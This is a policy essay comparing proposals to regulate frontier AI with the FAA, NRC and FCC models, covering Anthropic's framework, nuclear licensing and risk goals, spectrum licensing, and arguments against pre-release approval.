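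### Amodei's argument for an FAA for AI

In his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* (10 June 2026), Amodei compares AI with cars, aeroplanes and drugs because the modern economy needs all of them and each can kill many people if designed or operated badly. The comparison does not rely on any technical similarity between models and aircraft. He proposes that frontier models undergo technical tests and audits, and that the government block or reverse the release of any model that does not meet high safety standards.

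Much of the essay is about when to regulate. Amodei thought that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the worst risks would take or how best to test for them, so detailed laws would probably have regulated the wrong things. He had seen this happen with Anthropic's own voluntary safety policy. When the company wrote a fixed list of requirements for future models, those that mattered very little could take 95 per cent of the effort, while some of the biggest dangers were not on the list. Such mistakes are harder to correct in an act of Congress than in a company's own policy. Anthropic therefore supported laws, including ones in California and New York, that made developers publish their safety procedures and test results. This information would provide the evidence for stricter laws later.

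Amodei thinks the evidence now exists. His main example is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of its proposals, reports that in 2026 the model found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Criminals could use the same ability to attack banks or power grids.

This is a good answer, at least on cyberattacks, to people who said in 2023 that the dangers were speculative. It is less complete for the other dangers on his list. He writes that biological risks "may soon follow" and that serious risks from AI acting on its own may not be far behind. These are forecasts, and by his own account lawmakers regulate badly when they act on forecasts. He could reply that a biological attack would be much harder to contain than a cyberattack, so waiting for the same kind of proof would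 be reckless. He does write that severe biological risks may be harder to manage because the attacker has a strong advantage.

He thinks governments may need tougher controls if the most powerful systems come to resemble nuclear material that could be made into weapons, but he would not write those controls now. He is also wary of slow approval, though he does not give this as his reason for choosing the FAA. A drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process, which he blames partly on outdated pessimism about new drugs, and he wants the FDA to move faster as AI produces more of them.

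### Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework

On the same day Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework*, which turns the essay's section on safety into legal duties. The rules would apply to a developer that develops models that take more than 10^25 FLOP to train and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The compute threshold is a tenth of the one Anderljung and colleagues suggested, but the financial thresholds leave out small companies and most universities. Anthropic recommends that the government review the thresholds at least once a year.

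The duties concern four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make any of the other three worse. Each developer would have to publish and follow its own safety framework, explaining how it assesses these risks. It would publish test results when it released a significantly more capable model or one with much weaker safeguards. Every six months it would publish a report on the overall risk from its models, including risky models that only its own staff use. It would protect its models against theft and report critical incidents to a government agency within 15 days.

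Anthropic thinks companies should not be the only judges of their own models. Within six months of the law passing, each developer would have to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator with no financial interest in the company. The evaluator could examine the most capable models, read the full risk report and question the developer. It would then state in a published review whether it disagrees with the developer's main conclusions. Anthropic admits that there are not yet enough mature organisations to do this work, and that developers may pick the most lenient one. It suggests that the government rate the evaluators and, when the stakes are high, assign the best ones at random.

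The framework is less definite about how the government would stop a dangerous model. It offers "possible approaches" and leaves the choice to lawmakers. In the approach it sets out most fully, the agency reads the published documents and looks for one of four violations:

1. The developer has not completed or published the required reports or evaluations.
2. The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
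3. The evaluator did not have enough time or access.
4. The developer or the evaluator found that the models, as deployed, pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm despite the safeguards.

The agency could then seek a fine or a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrects the violation. In extreme cases it could seek limits on models already in use.

Anthropic also suggests three ways to restrain the agency, which lawmakers could adopt in any combination. They could require it to ask a court for each remedy, with faster or temporary orders in an emergency. They could let it act only on the four violations, not on its own assessment of a risk. And they could require it to treat equally capable models alike, with a quick appeal for developers.

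### How much of this resembles the FAA

The comparison below assumes that lawmakers adopt all three restraints.

| | FAA | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|
| If the agency does nothing | A new design cannot carry passengers | The developer can release the model |
| Safety standard | Federal regulations and a certification basis for each design | The developer's own safety framework, and a general test of significant catastrophic risk |
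| Who judges safety | The FAA, or people it authorises | The developer and an outside evaluator |
| Power after release | Directives, suspension or loss of certificates | A court may order fines, a ban on further releases or limits on use |
| Investigating accidents | A separate federal board | The developer reports to the agency |

The first row matters most. An aircraft manufacturer needs FAA approval, so delay costs it money. An AI developer under the framework needs no certificate, so if its model were dangerous, delay would hurt the public, because the model would remain on sale while the agency prepared its case. With all three restraints in place, the framework requires tests but gives the agency no veto of its own, so it is closer to the after-the-fact enforcement that Anderljung and colleagues described than to approval regulation.

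Barring the agency from acting on its own assessment could leave it unable to act in the case that worries Amodei. Suppose government scientists discovered that a new model could guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus, but a qualified evaluator had examined the model properly and missed it. None of the four violations would have occurred, so the agency could do nothing until the developer or the evaluator changed its conclusion. The FAA can ground an aircraft on its own evidence even if the manufacturer disagrees. If lawmakers left out the ban, the agency's power would be closer to the FAA's power over aircraft in service, though it still couldn't refuse a certificate as the FAA can.

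Anthropic reasonably argues for restraining a new agency more than an old one. The FAA's officials work under detailed rules, developed over decades, about what counts as safe. An AI agency would begin with almost no such rules, and its officials could favour one company or punish another in the name of safety. Anthropic had reason to take this risk seriously. Quartz reported that the Trump administration had put it on a national security blacklist, due to take effect later in 2026, after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

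Critics of rules proposed by AI companies say the rules serve the companies' commercial interests. Anthropic already tests its models for these dangers and employs people who write safety reports, so complying would cost it less than it would cost a rival starting from nothing. It also plans to spend substantial money supporting the proposal. The counterargument is that companies below the financial thresholds would be exempt however large their models, and that penalties would rise with global revenue, so Anthropic would have a lot to lose. Complying also wouldn't protect it from lawsuits.

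That reply addresses the effect on start-ups better than the effect on a mid-sized rival that has just crossed the threshold. It doesn't consider that a large developer expecting regulation may also have a commercial interest in an agency that has to go to court and cannot rely on its own judgement. Anthropic's optional restraints would limit the agency in this way, and OpenAI and Google would benefit from them as much as Anthropic would.

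## The NRC model: a licence to build and operate

A company needs approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) before it builds or runs a reactor, and the agency inspects the plant for the rest of its life. Under Anthropic's framework, by contrast, an AI developer may release a model unless the government finds a reason to stop it. The NRC's approval is narrower than an aircraft's type certificate because it authorises one licensee to build and run a plant at one site, as the agency's *Combined License Applications for New Reactors* explains. Another company that wants the same reactor elsewhere needs its own licence.

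### Two permissions for one plant

The oldest route to a licence, called Part 50 after its place in the Code of Federal Regulations, has two steps. According to Third Way's *New Nuclear Reactor Licensing 101*, 98 per cent of the nuclear plants operating in the United States used it.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process* describes how a company gets a construction permit. The company submits the design, data about the site and an analysis of how the plant would respond to hypothetical accidents. NRC staff examine the geology, the surrounding population, the emergency plans and the company's technical ability to run the plant. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an independent group of experts, also reviews the application. A board of one lawyer and two technical specialists then holds a public hearing, and members of the public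 can ask to take part as full parties.

The company must later apply for an operating licence, submitting the final design and its operating and emergency procedures. The staff and the committee review the plant again. This time the NRC holds a hearing only if someone with an interest in the decision asks for one.

A company could therefore finish a reactor and fail to get permission to run it. The Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry body, says concern about this led the NRC to create a second route, Part 52. Since 1989 a company has been able to apply for a combined licence, which covers construction and operation. The licence lists the inspections, tests and analyses the company must complete during construction, and the criteria for passing them. The NRC checks the results before it allows the plant to operate. Opponents can get a hearing at this stage only if they show that the plant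 has not met, or will not meet, the criteria.

Part 52 also lets companies settle some questions early. An early site permit approves a location for 10 to 20 years, before anyone has chosen a reactor for it. A design certification approves a standard reactor for 15 years without naming a site. When a company applies for a combined licence using both, nobody can reopen the questions that the permit and certification settled. The NRC can change a certified design only if the design broke the rules in force when the agency certified it, or if the public would otherwise lack adequate protection.

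An AI regulator could usefully copy the NRC's list of tests and pass marks, which resembles the certification plan in *Certified Safe*. Copying the 15-year guarantee would be a mistake, because people keep learning about a model after its release and the regulator would need to reopen its decision far more easily than the NRC can.

### A third route for new kinds of reactor

The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, wrote Part 50 in 1956 around light-water reactors, which use ordinary water as a coolant. Companies with other designs had to ask for exemptions from requirements that made no sense for those designs. In March 2026 the NRC issued Part 53, which works for any type of reactor (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, *NRC Unveils First New Reactor Licensing Process in Decades to Speed Deployment*, 2026). The rule took effect on 29 April, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes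 new licensing framework for advanced reactors*, and companies may still choose the older routes.

Part 53 is less prescriptive than Parts 50 and 52, as Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) points out, but applicants have more to prove. They must build robust risk models and show that their designs meet performance criteria, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors*.

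AI rules could become outdated in the same way, and much faster. A regulator could try to avoid this by setting a required level of safety and letting developers decide how to reach it. But the nuclear industry could make those decisions because it already had a method for calculating risk.

### Calculating the chance of core damage

The first reactor regulators had no method for probabilistic risk assessment. They imagined severe accidents, made pessimistic assumptions about them and asked whether the plant's defences would protect the public. *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a Nuclear Regulatory Commission history by Hossein Nourbakhsh, dates the first workable method for light-water reactors to a 1975 study.

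Analysts start with an event that disturbs the plant, such as a broken pipe or a power cut, and work through the safety systems that would then be needed. They use fault trees to estimate how likely each system is to fail.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plant loses its outside electricity supply once in 20 years. Two diesel generators should then start and power the cooling pumps. Each fails to start 2 per cent of the time, so if the failures are independent, the chance of losing both is 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004. Contaminated fuel or a flood might also disable both together, with a probability of 0.0006. The fault tree adds these two possibilities to get 0.001. Batteries keep the plant safe for a few hours, but there is a 20 per cent chance that nobody restores the power in time. The yearly chance of core damage, in which the fuel overheats and suffers severe damage, is

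0.05 × 0.001 × 0.2 = 0.00001

or one in 100,000. The analysts repeat this for fires, earthquakes and every other starting event they can identify, and add up the results. The total is the core damage frequency for the whole reactor, whereas the FAA sets its limit for each kind of failure.

### The safety goals of 1986

An estimate of risk is useful to a regulator only if the regulator knows how much risk to accept. In 1979, shortly after the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, the advisory committee urged the NRC to set numerical goals for acceptable risk. The NRC began trying out a first version in 1983 and adopted a final policy in August 1986.

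The policy has two goals in words. A nuclear plant should add no significant risk to the life or health of any individual. Its risk to society should be no greater than that of competing ways to generate electricity, or at least comparable, and should not add significantly to other risks. Two numerical objectives support them:

- For an average person within a mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1 per cent of the risk from all other accidents.
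- For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be at most 0.1 per cent of the risk from all other causes.

For example, if other accidents killed 5 people in 10,000 each year, the first objective would allow the plant to add a yearly risk of 5 in 10 million.

People often quote a safety goal of a core damage frequency below one in 10,000 per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year). The 1983 version of the NRC's safety goal policy included this figure for a large-scale core melt, but the NRC left it out of the 1986 policy. In 1990 the commissioners brought it back as a "very useful subsidiary benchmark" for judging rules that aim to prevent accidents. They also decided that the uncertainties were too large to make such numbers a condition of a licence. The legal test is "adequate protection" of the public, a term that Congress did not define. The NRC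 applies this test case by case, and usually presumes that a plant passes if it complies with the agency's regulations.

American reactors have not run long enough to establish whether they meet the benchmark of one core damage accident per 10,000 reactor-years. They had run for almost 4,000 reactor-years by the end of 2025, according to Balch & Bingham's *NRC Proposes Key Changes to Reactor Licensing Regulations* (2026). At the benchmark rate, we would expect 0.4 accidents on average in that time. One accident would be consistent with the benchmark, but also with a rate several times worse.

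The NRC had even more trouble with a guideline that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million reactor-years. Its staff spent years trying to define "large". In 1993 they concluded that any definition would make the guideline several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives, and the commissioners let them stop.

This history supports the case for licensing AI before anyone can measure its risks precisely. Between 1954 and 1978, before the safety goals existed, the United States authorised 133 reactors that companies later completed. But the early regulators could at least estimate an upper limit on the harm from a hypothetical accident. The worst outcome of a new AI model is much harder to estimate, so a regulator that made pessimistic assumptions could reject almost any model.

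### A new mission for the NRC

Congress and President Trump have since told the NRC to give more weight to the benefits of nuclear power. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 requires the agency to regulate efficiently and without unnecessarily limiting nuclear energy or its benefits to society. Trump's May 2025 executive order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025), made "facilitating nuclear power while ensuring reactor safety" part of the agency's mission.

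Trump argued that the NRC had tried to protect people from the most remote risks without properly counting the costs. He also objected to its practice of charging applicants by the hour, because longer reviews bring in more money. The order gives the NRC 18 months to decide on an application to build and operate a new reactor, and a year to decide on an application to keep an existing one running. Caps on the hourly fees are meant to enforce these deadlines. The order also required the NRC to rewrite its regulations, proposing new rules within nine months and issuing final ones within 18 months, by late November 2026.

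The central proposal came out on 1 July 2026, more than four months late. It covers almost every stage from design to decommissioning, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Proposes Most Comprehensive Modernization of Reactor Licensing in Decades* (2026). In August the American Nuclear Society's *NRC shares more on reactor licensing proposed rule at virtual Q&A* (2026) reported that the final version was due in December.

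The NRC finished some narrower rules sooner. In October it let applicants reuse test results from demonstration reactors that the Departments of Energy and Defense had authorised. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that critics, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, said this could bypass independent civilian oversight. The NRC replied that it would still review every application itself. The National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) reports that a rule published in November set an 18-month schedule for the most complex contested hearings. The rule applies to cases announced from 3 December. Another November rule limits the advisory committee to reviews that the NRC thinks the law requires, with a focus on "novel or noteworthy" safety issues. It will take effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant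 objections, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026).

The agency is also removing some of its language about keeping radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable". According to the American Nuclear Society's *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC*, the agency's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the term set an open-ended expectation and that removing it would not lower safety standards. No reactor licensed under the new rules has run long enough to show whether the changes as a whole affect safety.

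Anyone who proposes an NRC for AI should therefore explain which version of the agency they mean. An agency that must also help its industry grow will treat a doubtful application differently from one that considers only safety. Reviews would still be slow for AI under the new deadlines. Developers release new frontier models every few months, so a model could be obsolete before an 18-month review ended.

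### Licences for training runs and data centres

In a policy blueprint published in May 2023, Microsoft proposed licences for the developers of highly capable models and for the data centres that train or run them. ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, has a stricter plan. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* describes three licences:

- A training licence for any model that takes more than 10^25 FLOP to train. The developer would have to submit plans for reducing risk and for shutting the system down.
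- A compute licence for cloud providers and data centres that can perform more than 10^17 FLOP per second. They would have to track their hardware and know who their customers are.
- An application licence for anyone who builds a product on a licensed model. The applicant would declare the product's purpose and sector, and would have to report changes that made the model more capable.

ControlAI compares its commission to the Securities and Exchange Commission and its fees to the FDA's, but the first two licences are closer to the NRC's. The developer needs permission before it starts work, and the operator of the building needs permission too.

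A data centre running exactly at the threshold of 10^17 FLOP per second, which about 100 of Nvidia's H100 chips can reach, would need 10^8 seconds, or a little over three years, to reach the training threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The low speed threshold would make it harder for a developer to avoid the rules by splitting a training run among small sites, but the regulator would have to license many sites that could never train a frontier model alone.

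ControlAI also wants the regulator to ban two kinds of AI, even below the thresholds: systems that surpass human intelligence in general tasks and systems that improve or develop other AI systems. The second ban would disrupt work that is already routine. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that AI models write most of the code at major AI companies. The NRC has no comparable task, because it does not have to decide whether a reactor is too capable to be allowed.

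### Sunstein's AI Regulatory Commission

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein drew more on the NRC's structure than on its licensing. His essay *The AI Regulatory Commission* (Sunstein, 2026), published in September, called for a new agency "now". He preferred a five-member commission with a chair, like the NRC, to an agency with a single head, like the EPA, because a group deliberates more and brings in more points of view.

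Sunstein thinks the commission should be able to investigate companies, demand regular reports, make rules and impose civil penalties. It should also be able to issue emergency orders against imminent or catastrophic threats. He writes that the commission "might" have the power to grant licences, but that this is not clear. Without that power, it would have the NRC's structure but would regulate mostly after the fact.

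He would like the commission to be independent of the president, but doubts that Congress can still arrange this after recent Supreme Court decisions. He suggests that a president could instead publicly promise to remove members only for cause. Nobody could enforce that promise, and the NRC's recent history is a reason to doubt that it would be enough. Congress created the NRC as an independent agency, but Trump ordered it to change its mission, cut staff and rewrite its rules. A promise about dismissals would not prevent a similar order to an AI commission.

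### Reactors, nuclear material and models

A reactor licence mainly guards against an accident at a plant. Amodei's comparison of future AI systems with "weaponizable nuclear materials" concerns a different hazard, a threat to humanity and not only to public safety. Controls on weapons material deal with who may hold it and whether someone could steal it. Those questions are often more relevant to a model whose trained parameters fit on a set of disks.

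In a 1956 letter to Congress, the Atomic Energy Commission said that public safety depended on recognising every possible accident that could release dangerous amounts of radioactive material, making such accidents acceptably unlikely, and using containment and isolation to protect people if one happened anyway.

Nobody can yet identify in advance the accidents a frontier model might cause. Reactor engineers know what is in the core, how much heat it produces and what happens when cooling stops. They have still missed accidents, and the advisory committee warned in 1987 that every risk analysis would be incomplete. But AI developers have no comparable account of how a model produces its behaviour, and no agreed list of the ways it can fail.

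The second is difficult because much of the danger from AI comes from people who want to cause harm. Engineers can measure how often a diesel generator fails, but an attacker looks for the weakest safeguard and tries again when an attempt fails. Sabotage was one of the reasons the advisory committee doubted, in 1980, that anyone could show with high confidence that a reactor's fuel would melt much less often than once in 10,000 years.

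The analogy is weakest on isolation. The NRC considers how many people live near a plant, and its safety goals use distances of one mile and ten miles, because radiation does most of its harm close to the reactor. An AI model poses no special danger to the people who live near its data centre. Someone on another continent can misuse it, and a stolen copy can run in a building that no regulator has inspected.

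Defenders of the comparison reply that the regulator can act before there is anything to copy, because frontier training is large, expensive and hard to hide. Performing 10^26 FLOP in 100 days would take more than 10^19 FLOP per second, over 100 times ControlAI's limit for a data centre. That would require more than 10,000 H100 chips at full speed, and more in practice because chips run well below it. The developer also has to buy the chips and find enough electricity for them, which involves suppliers and contracts that can be traced. An inspector could visit such a site much as NRC inspectors visit a reactor.

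A regulator could probably find frontier developers as long as training needs so much hardware, but finding them would not help an inspector judge whether a model is safe. A training licence could still set useful conditions before the work begins, such as protection against theft and a requirement to stop if the model develops a dangerous capability. It would also have to cover publication of the model's parameters.

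## The FCC model: spectrum licences and a sector commission

The FCC licenses radio transmitters mainly to prevent interference between them, whereas the NRC licenses reactors because they are dangerous. The FCC does two other jobs that people might want to copy for AI. It makes manufacturers show that phones, toys and other devices meet technical standards before they go on sale, and its commissioners write rules for the communications industry.

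Senator Michael Bennet and Tom Wheeler, who chaired the FCC from 2013 to 2017, have called for a new commission to oversee digital technology, including AI. Bennet's bill does not require companies to get a licence, and Wheeler has argued against licensing AI models.

### Sharing the airwaves

If two nearby stations transmit on the same frequency, they interfere with each other and listeners may hear neither clearly. *Radio Regulation Revisited* (Moss and Fein, 2003) reports that the Commerce Department tried to prevent this in the early 1920s by assigning licences. In 1926 a federal court ruled that the department had no authority to assign wavelengths or hours of operation. The department did not appeal, and widespread interference followed.

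Congress responded with the Radio Act of 1927, which created a Federal Radio Commission to grant licences that served the "public interest, convenience, or necessity". The Communications Act of 1934 kept this system and transferred licensing to the FCC. In 1943 the Supreme Court upheld the system, reasoning that the radio spectrum was too small for everyone who wanted to use it.

The public-interest test did not determine which of several good applicants should get a frequency, so the FCC at first compared them at hearings, where each paid lawyers and engineers to argue that it deserved a valuable licence for free. The agency switched to lotteries in 1982, and Congress authorised auctions in 1993, according to Penn State's *FCC Spectrum Auction Data*. At the first auction, in July 1994, the FCC sold ten paging licences for $617 million. Auctions stopped after Congress let the FCC's authority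 to hold them lapse in 2023, but they have since resumed, and in June 2026 the agency sold 200 licences for more than $3.5 billion after 72 rounds of bidding (FCC, 2026).

In *Auctioning Spectrum Rights* (2001), Kwerel and Strack, two FCC staff members, argue that auctions give licences to the companies that can use them best. The bidders' money goes to the public instead of to lawyers and lobbyists. The Congressional Budget Office found that auctions were faster and cheaper than hearings or lotteries.

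An auction decides only who gets a licence. Kwerel and Strack point out that the licence can carry exactly the same conditions as one awarded by a hearing or a lottery. So an auction would not help decide whether an AI model is safe to release. A high bid would show that the developer expected to make money from the model, and a dangerous model might be very profitable.

### Coase's objection

The economist Ronald Coase proposed auctions in his 1959 article "The Federal Communications Commission". He thought the Supreme Court had misunderstood the problem, because almost every resource is scarce. Land is scarce too, and nobody can grow wheat on a field while others park cars on it. Landowners avoid this conflict because each has the right to exclude others and can sell that right. Coase wanted the government to create similar rights to frequencies and let the owners trade them.

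He also thought regulators were wrong to try to minimise interference, because some interference is worth tolerating. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a broadcaster makes an extra $90,000 a year by transmitting at full power, but its signal costs a taxi firm on a neighbouring frequency $40,000 a year in missed calls. A ban on full power would leave the two firms together $50,000 a year worse off. If the taxi firm owned the right to a clear signal, the broadcaster could buy it for between $40,000 and $90,000 a year. If a filter costing $10,000 a year would protect the taxi radios, the broadcaster could pay for that instead.

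A regulator could order the same solution if it knew all three figures. Coase doubted that it could know them, because the information is scattered among all the businesses that use radio or might want to. The FCC's investigations sometimes took years and still uncovered only part of it.

When Coase presented his ideas to the FCC, the first question was "is this all a big joke?", according to Reason's *Ronald Coase vs. the Broadcast Monopolists*. Dallas Smythe, a former chief economist of the agency, objected that a spectrum market would need almost perfect competition to work. *Radio Spectrum and the Disruptive Clarity of Ronald Coase* (Hazlett, Porter and Smith, 2011) quotes Coase's answer that government allocation also costs money, makes mistakes and can encourage monopoly, so a rather imperfect market may still be better.

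Dale Hatfield and Phil Weiser later raised a more practical difficulty, that it is hard to say exactly what the owner of a frequency owns. Radio signals spill across borders and into neighbouring channels, and their strength changes with the time of day and the season. Hazlett and colleagues reply that a regulator faces the same difficulty. The FCC dealt with it in television by leaving wide gaps between channels, and about 83 per cent of local channels carried no broadcasts.

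The success of auctions is good evidence for Coase's view that licences can be allocated by price, but weaker evidence for full private ownership of spectrum, which the United States has never adopted. Mobile operators can largely choose their own technology and services, but the government still decides what much of the spectrum is used for.

### The political case for licences

Lawmakers in the 1920s knew that they could treat frequencies as property. In 1926 an Illinois court ordered a newer station to stay at least 50 kilocycles away from a frequency that another station was already using. Hazlett argued in 1990 that Congress rejected this approach out of self-interest. In his account, established broadcasters accepted a duty to serve the public in exchange for protection from new competitors, and politicians gained influence over a powerful industry.

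Moss and Fein agree that lawmakers knew about the alternative of private ownership, but think they had a better reason to reject it. If frequencies were for sale, a few rich owners might control the country's most powerful means of persuasion. Newspapers also had political influence, but there was no obvious limit on how many could exist, so they did not need licences. In Moss and Fein's view, Congress would have accepted private ownership if radio had been less influential or frequencies more plentiful.

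This answers Coase's charge that the government misunderstood economics, but it does not show that licensing achieved its political purpose. In *Licensing AI is not the answer*, published by Brookings in 2024, Wheeler writes that broadcast licences were supposed to promote competition, fairness and a diversity of voices, but the industry persuaded the government to weaken or drop these expectations. The licences made their holders rich, and the holders used the resulting political power to protect their interests.

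### Computing power and interference

The usual reason for licensing spectrum does not apply to computing power. Computing power is scarce in Coase's sense, because a company training a frontier model uses thousands of chips that nobody else can use at the same time. But the company can buy or rent chips at a market price, and manufacturers can make more. Two companies can also train models in neighbouring data centres without interfering with each other. Even ControlAI's proposed compute licence is meant to track hardware and customers, not to divide a fixed supply among competing applicants.

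A better argument for rationing would be political. If a few companies controlled most of the computing power, and AI shaped public opinion as radio once did, the government might have the same reason to step in as Congress had in 1927. Wheeler has said that three companies control two-thirds of America's cloud computing capacity, according to longform.social. Even then, the government would not need to license each model. In spectrum auctions it can cap how much spectrum one company may hold in a market, and a similar cap on computing power would deal with concentration more directly than licensing would.

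Coase's argument is much weaker against a licence meant to prevent accidents or attacks. The broadcaster and the taxi firm can identify each other and agree on a price, but people who might die in an epidemic started with an AI model's help cannot bargain with its developer beforehand. Coase wanted economists to compare the real costs of markets and government, and here bargaining would be prohibitively costly. A regulator might still do a bad job, but private deals could not replace it.

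The FCC also has an easier job because it usually knows what it has to protect. It plans to auction frequencies in the Upper C-band and has worked with the FAA to protect radio altimeters, which tell pilots their height above the ground. The FCC has proposed that the winning bidders pay for rebates on better altimeters, much as the broadcaster in the example pays for a filter. The agency knows which instruments are at risk and can have engineers test them. An AI regulator would often have to act without knowing who might be hurt or what would protect them.

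### Wheeler's doubts about licensing AI

In 2023 Wheeler included licensing among the possible ways to regulate AI, according to the Benton Institute's *The three challenges of AI regulation*. In his later Brookings essay, he thought licensing was the wrong main tool. The FCC oversees more than three million spectrum licences, and he found them a "blunt instrument" for controlling how companies behave. He expected AI licences to enrich the largest developers and keep competitors out, as spectrum licences had.

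Part of this problem comes from the nature of spectrum. A mobile operator's licence is valuable because rivals cannot use the same frequencies in the same place. An AI agency, by contrast, could license every developer that met its standards. Large developers would still have an advantage if the standards were expensive to meet, but a licence would not automatically give them a monopoly.

Wheeler's other objection is that people would ignore the rules. The FCC already hunts for pirate radio stations with vehicles that can trace a signal to its source. During his tenure it shut down one that consisted of a laptop and an ordinary transmitter hidden in a Brooklyn attic. He expects "pirate AI" to be just as easy, because anyone can download an open-weight model and change it. It would also be easier to hide, because someone running a model on their own computer doesn't broadcast a signal that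 can be traced.

This is a good objection to licensing a model's users. It is less persuasive against licensing a frontier model's developer before the developer publishes the parameters, because no copies are circulating yet. Wheeler is mostly worried about fraud, discrimination and fake video, harms that people can cause with smaller models that a frontier licence would not cover.

### Testing radio equipment before sale

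The FCC's equipment rules are closer to what many people want for AI, because a product has to meet a standard before it goes on sale. Anyone who wants to import or market a device that emits radio energy in the United States must first show that it complies with the FCC's requirements (Federal Register, 2017).

The devices most likely to cause harmful interference need certification. According to the FCC's *Approval Guide*, the manufacturer registers with the FCC and then applies to a private Telecommunication Certification Body. An FCC-recognised laboratory tests the device, and the certification body reviews the results and decides whether to grant the certificate. The FCC publishes technical information about every certified device in a database. Suppliers of many other products can declare compliance without applying to a certification body.

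An AI regulator could divide models in the same way, sending the riskiest to outside testers and accepting the developer's word on the rest. These testers could block a release, unlike the independent evaluators in Anthropic's framework.

Copying the tests would be much harder. A laboratory can measure how much radio energy a toy emits and compare the result with a published limit. There is no agreed unit for how much a model helps someone make a biological weapon, and no limit to compare it with. Private testers would have to set the safety standard as well as check whether a model meets it, so two of them could reach opposite conclusions about the same model without either making a mistake.

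Wheeler takes a broader lesson from the equipment rules. His favourite example is Tickle Me Elmo, a talking toy that had to meet the FCC's limits because its electronics emitted a weak signal. The FCC cared only whether the toy would disturb other users of the spectrum, not how the manufacturer designed it. Wheeler wants AI standards that similarly focus on effects and apply to all developers, large and small. But a model's effects, unlike a toy's signal, depend heavily on what its users ask it to do.

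### A commission for digital platforms

Two days after Altman called for a licensing agency, Bennet and Senator Peter Welch introduced the *Digital Platform Commission Act of 2023*. It would have created a Federal Digital Platform Commission with five members, no more than three of them from the same party. In a letter to the Senate majority leader, Bennet (2023) compared its powers to those of the FCC and the Securities and Exchange Commission. The bill would have required the commission to regulate in line with the "public interest, convenience, and necessity", almost the same words as in the 1927 Act.

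The bill covered social networks, search engines, online shops and services offering content "primarily generated by algorithmic processes". This would include a chatbot such as ChatGPT. The commission could make rules for these services and investigate the companies behind them. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2024) from Bennet's office, the commission could fine a company up to 15 per cent of its annual global revenue. The commission's budget would have grown from $100 million to $500 million a year by 2027.

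A Code Council would have helped write the rules. A third of its 18 members would represent digital platforms, a third would be academics, public-interest groups and other experts with no financial stake, and a third would be technical specialists. The council would take six months to a year to propose a code, and the commission would then have 45 to 90 days to accept or reject it, so a new code would take about seven to 15 months. That is reasonable for general rules that apply to many models, but would be far too slow for approving individual ones.

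Wheeler wants a similar division of labour, in which companies, government and civil society develop standards together and a new agency approves and enforces them. He thinks industry groups can keep up with the technology but tend to ignore its effects on society. He also thinks existing agencies lack the culture, structure and staff for the job (Frazier, Rozenshtein and colleagues, 2024, *Former FCC Chair Tom Wheeler on AI Regulation*).

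The main advantage of a commission is that Congress would not need to pass a new law whenever the technology changed. But broad powers would not stop the industry from gradually weakening the commission's rules, as Wheeler says broadcasters did at the FCC. Bennet's bill included some protection against this. Commissioners could have no financial interest in the companies they regulated, and after five years an independent panel would advise Congress on whether to keep the commission.

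Congress did not pass the *Digital Platform Commission Act of 2023*, which AGORA lists as defunct. The bill was poorly suited to the dangers that worried Altman. Its findings mention AI mainly as something that could worsen the harms of social media, such as disinformation and damage to children's mental health. It provided for special rules on auditing algorithms, but only for "systemically important" platforms, which must have significant engagement among their users. A chatbot whose users talk only to the model might not qualify, however capable it was. The bill also did not require developers to test models before releasing them, and it would not have covered a company that used a dangerous model only in its own laboratory, because the company would not have been running a digital platform.

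## The case against requiring permission before release

Wheeler opposes licences for AI models but still wants a new agency. Many other opponents of licensing don't want a new agency either. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson argued against both in *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”* (2023), published less than three weeks after Altman's Senate testimony. Thierer worked at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, and Chilson had been chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission. They point out that the United States has never had a regulator for computers, software or consumer electronics. It has relied on the courts, consumer protection law, competition, and agencies that oversee particular uses, such as medical devices.

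Thierer and Chilson argue that a new agency makes sense only if it would gather expertise that the government lacks. AI engineers share a core of technical knowledge, but judging AI in policing takes different knowledge from judging AI in music, and existing agencies already have much of it. An agency in charge of every use of AI would end up regulating the whole economy. They would instead examine each use separately and strengthen an existing agency where markets and current rules leave a serious risk.

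This argument is strong against a body with powers as broad as Hawley and Blumenthal proposed, but weak against a small agency that deals only with the gravest dangers. Finding out whether a model can help someone make a virus or attack a power grid takes specialised skill, which the agencies that oversee cars and medicines had little reason to develop.

Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, mostly at Stanford, are less hostile to regulation in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2023). They ask whether a rule would reduce the harm it targets and whether anyone could comply with it, and they doubt that licensing meets either standard. A car crash test imitates common accidents, but a regulator would struggle to write a similar test for a general-purpose model because nobody knows all its uses when it is finished. Licensing might also target the wrong thing. If the danger is a home-made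 virus, controls on laboratories and raw materials might prevent more harm than controls on chatbots.

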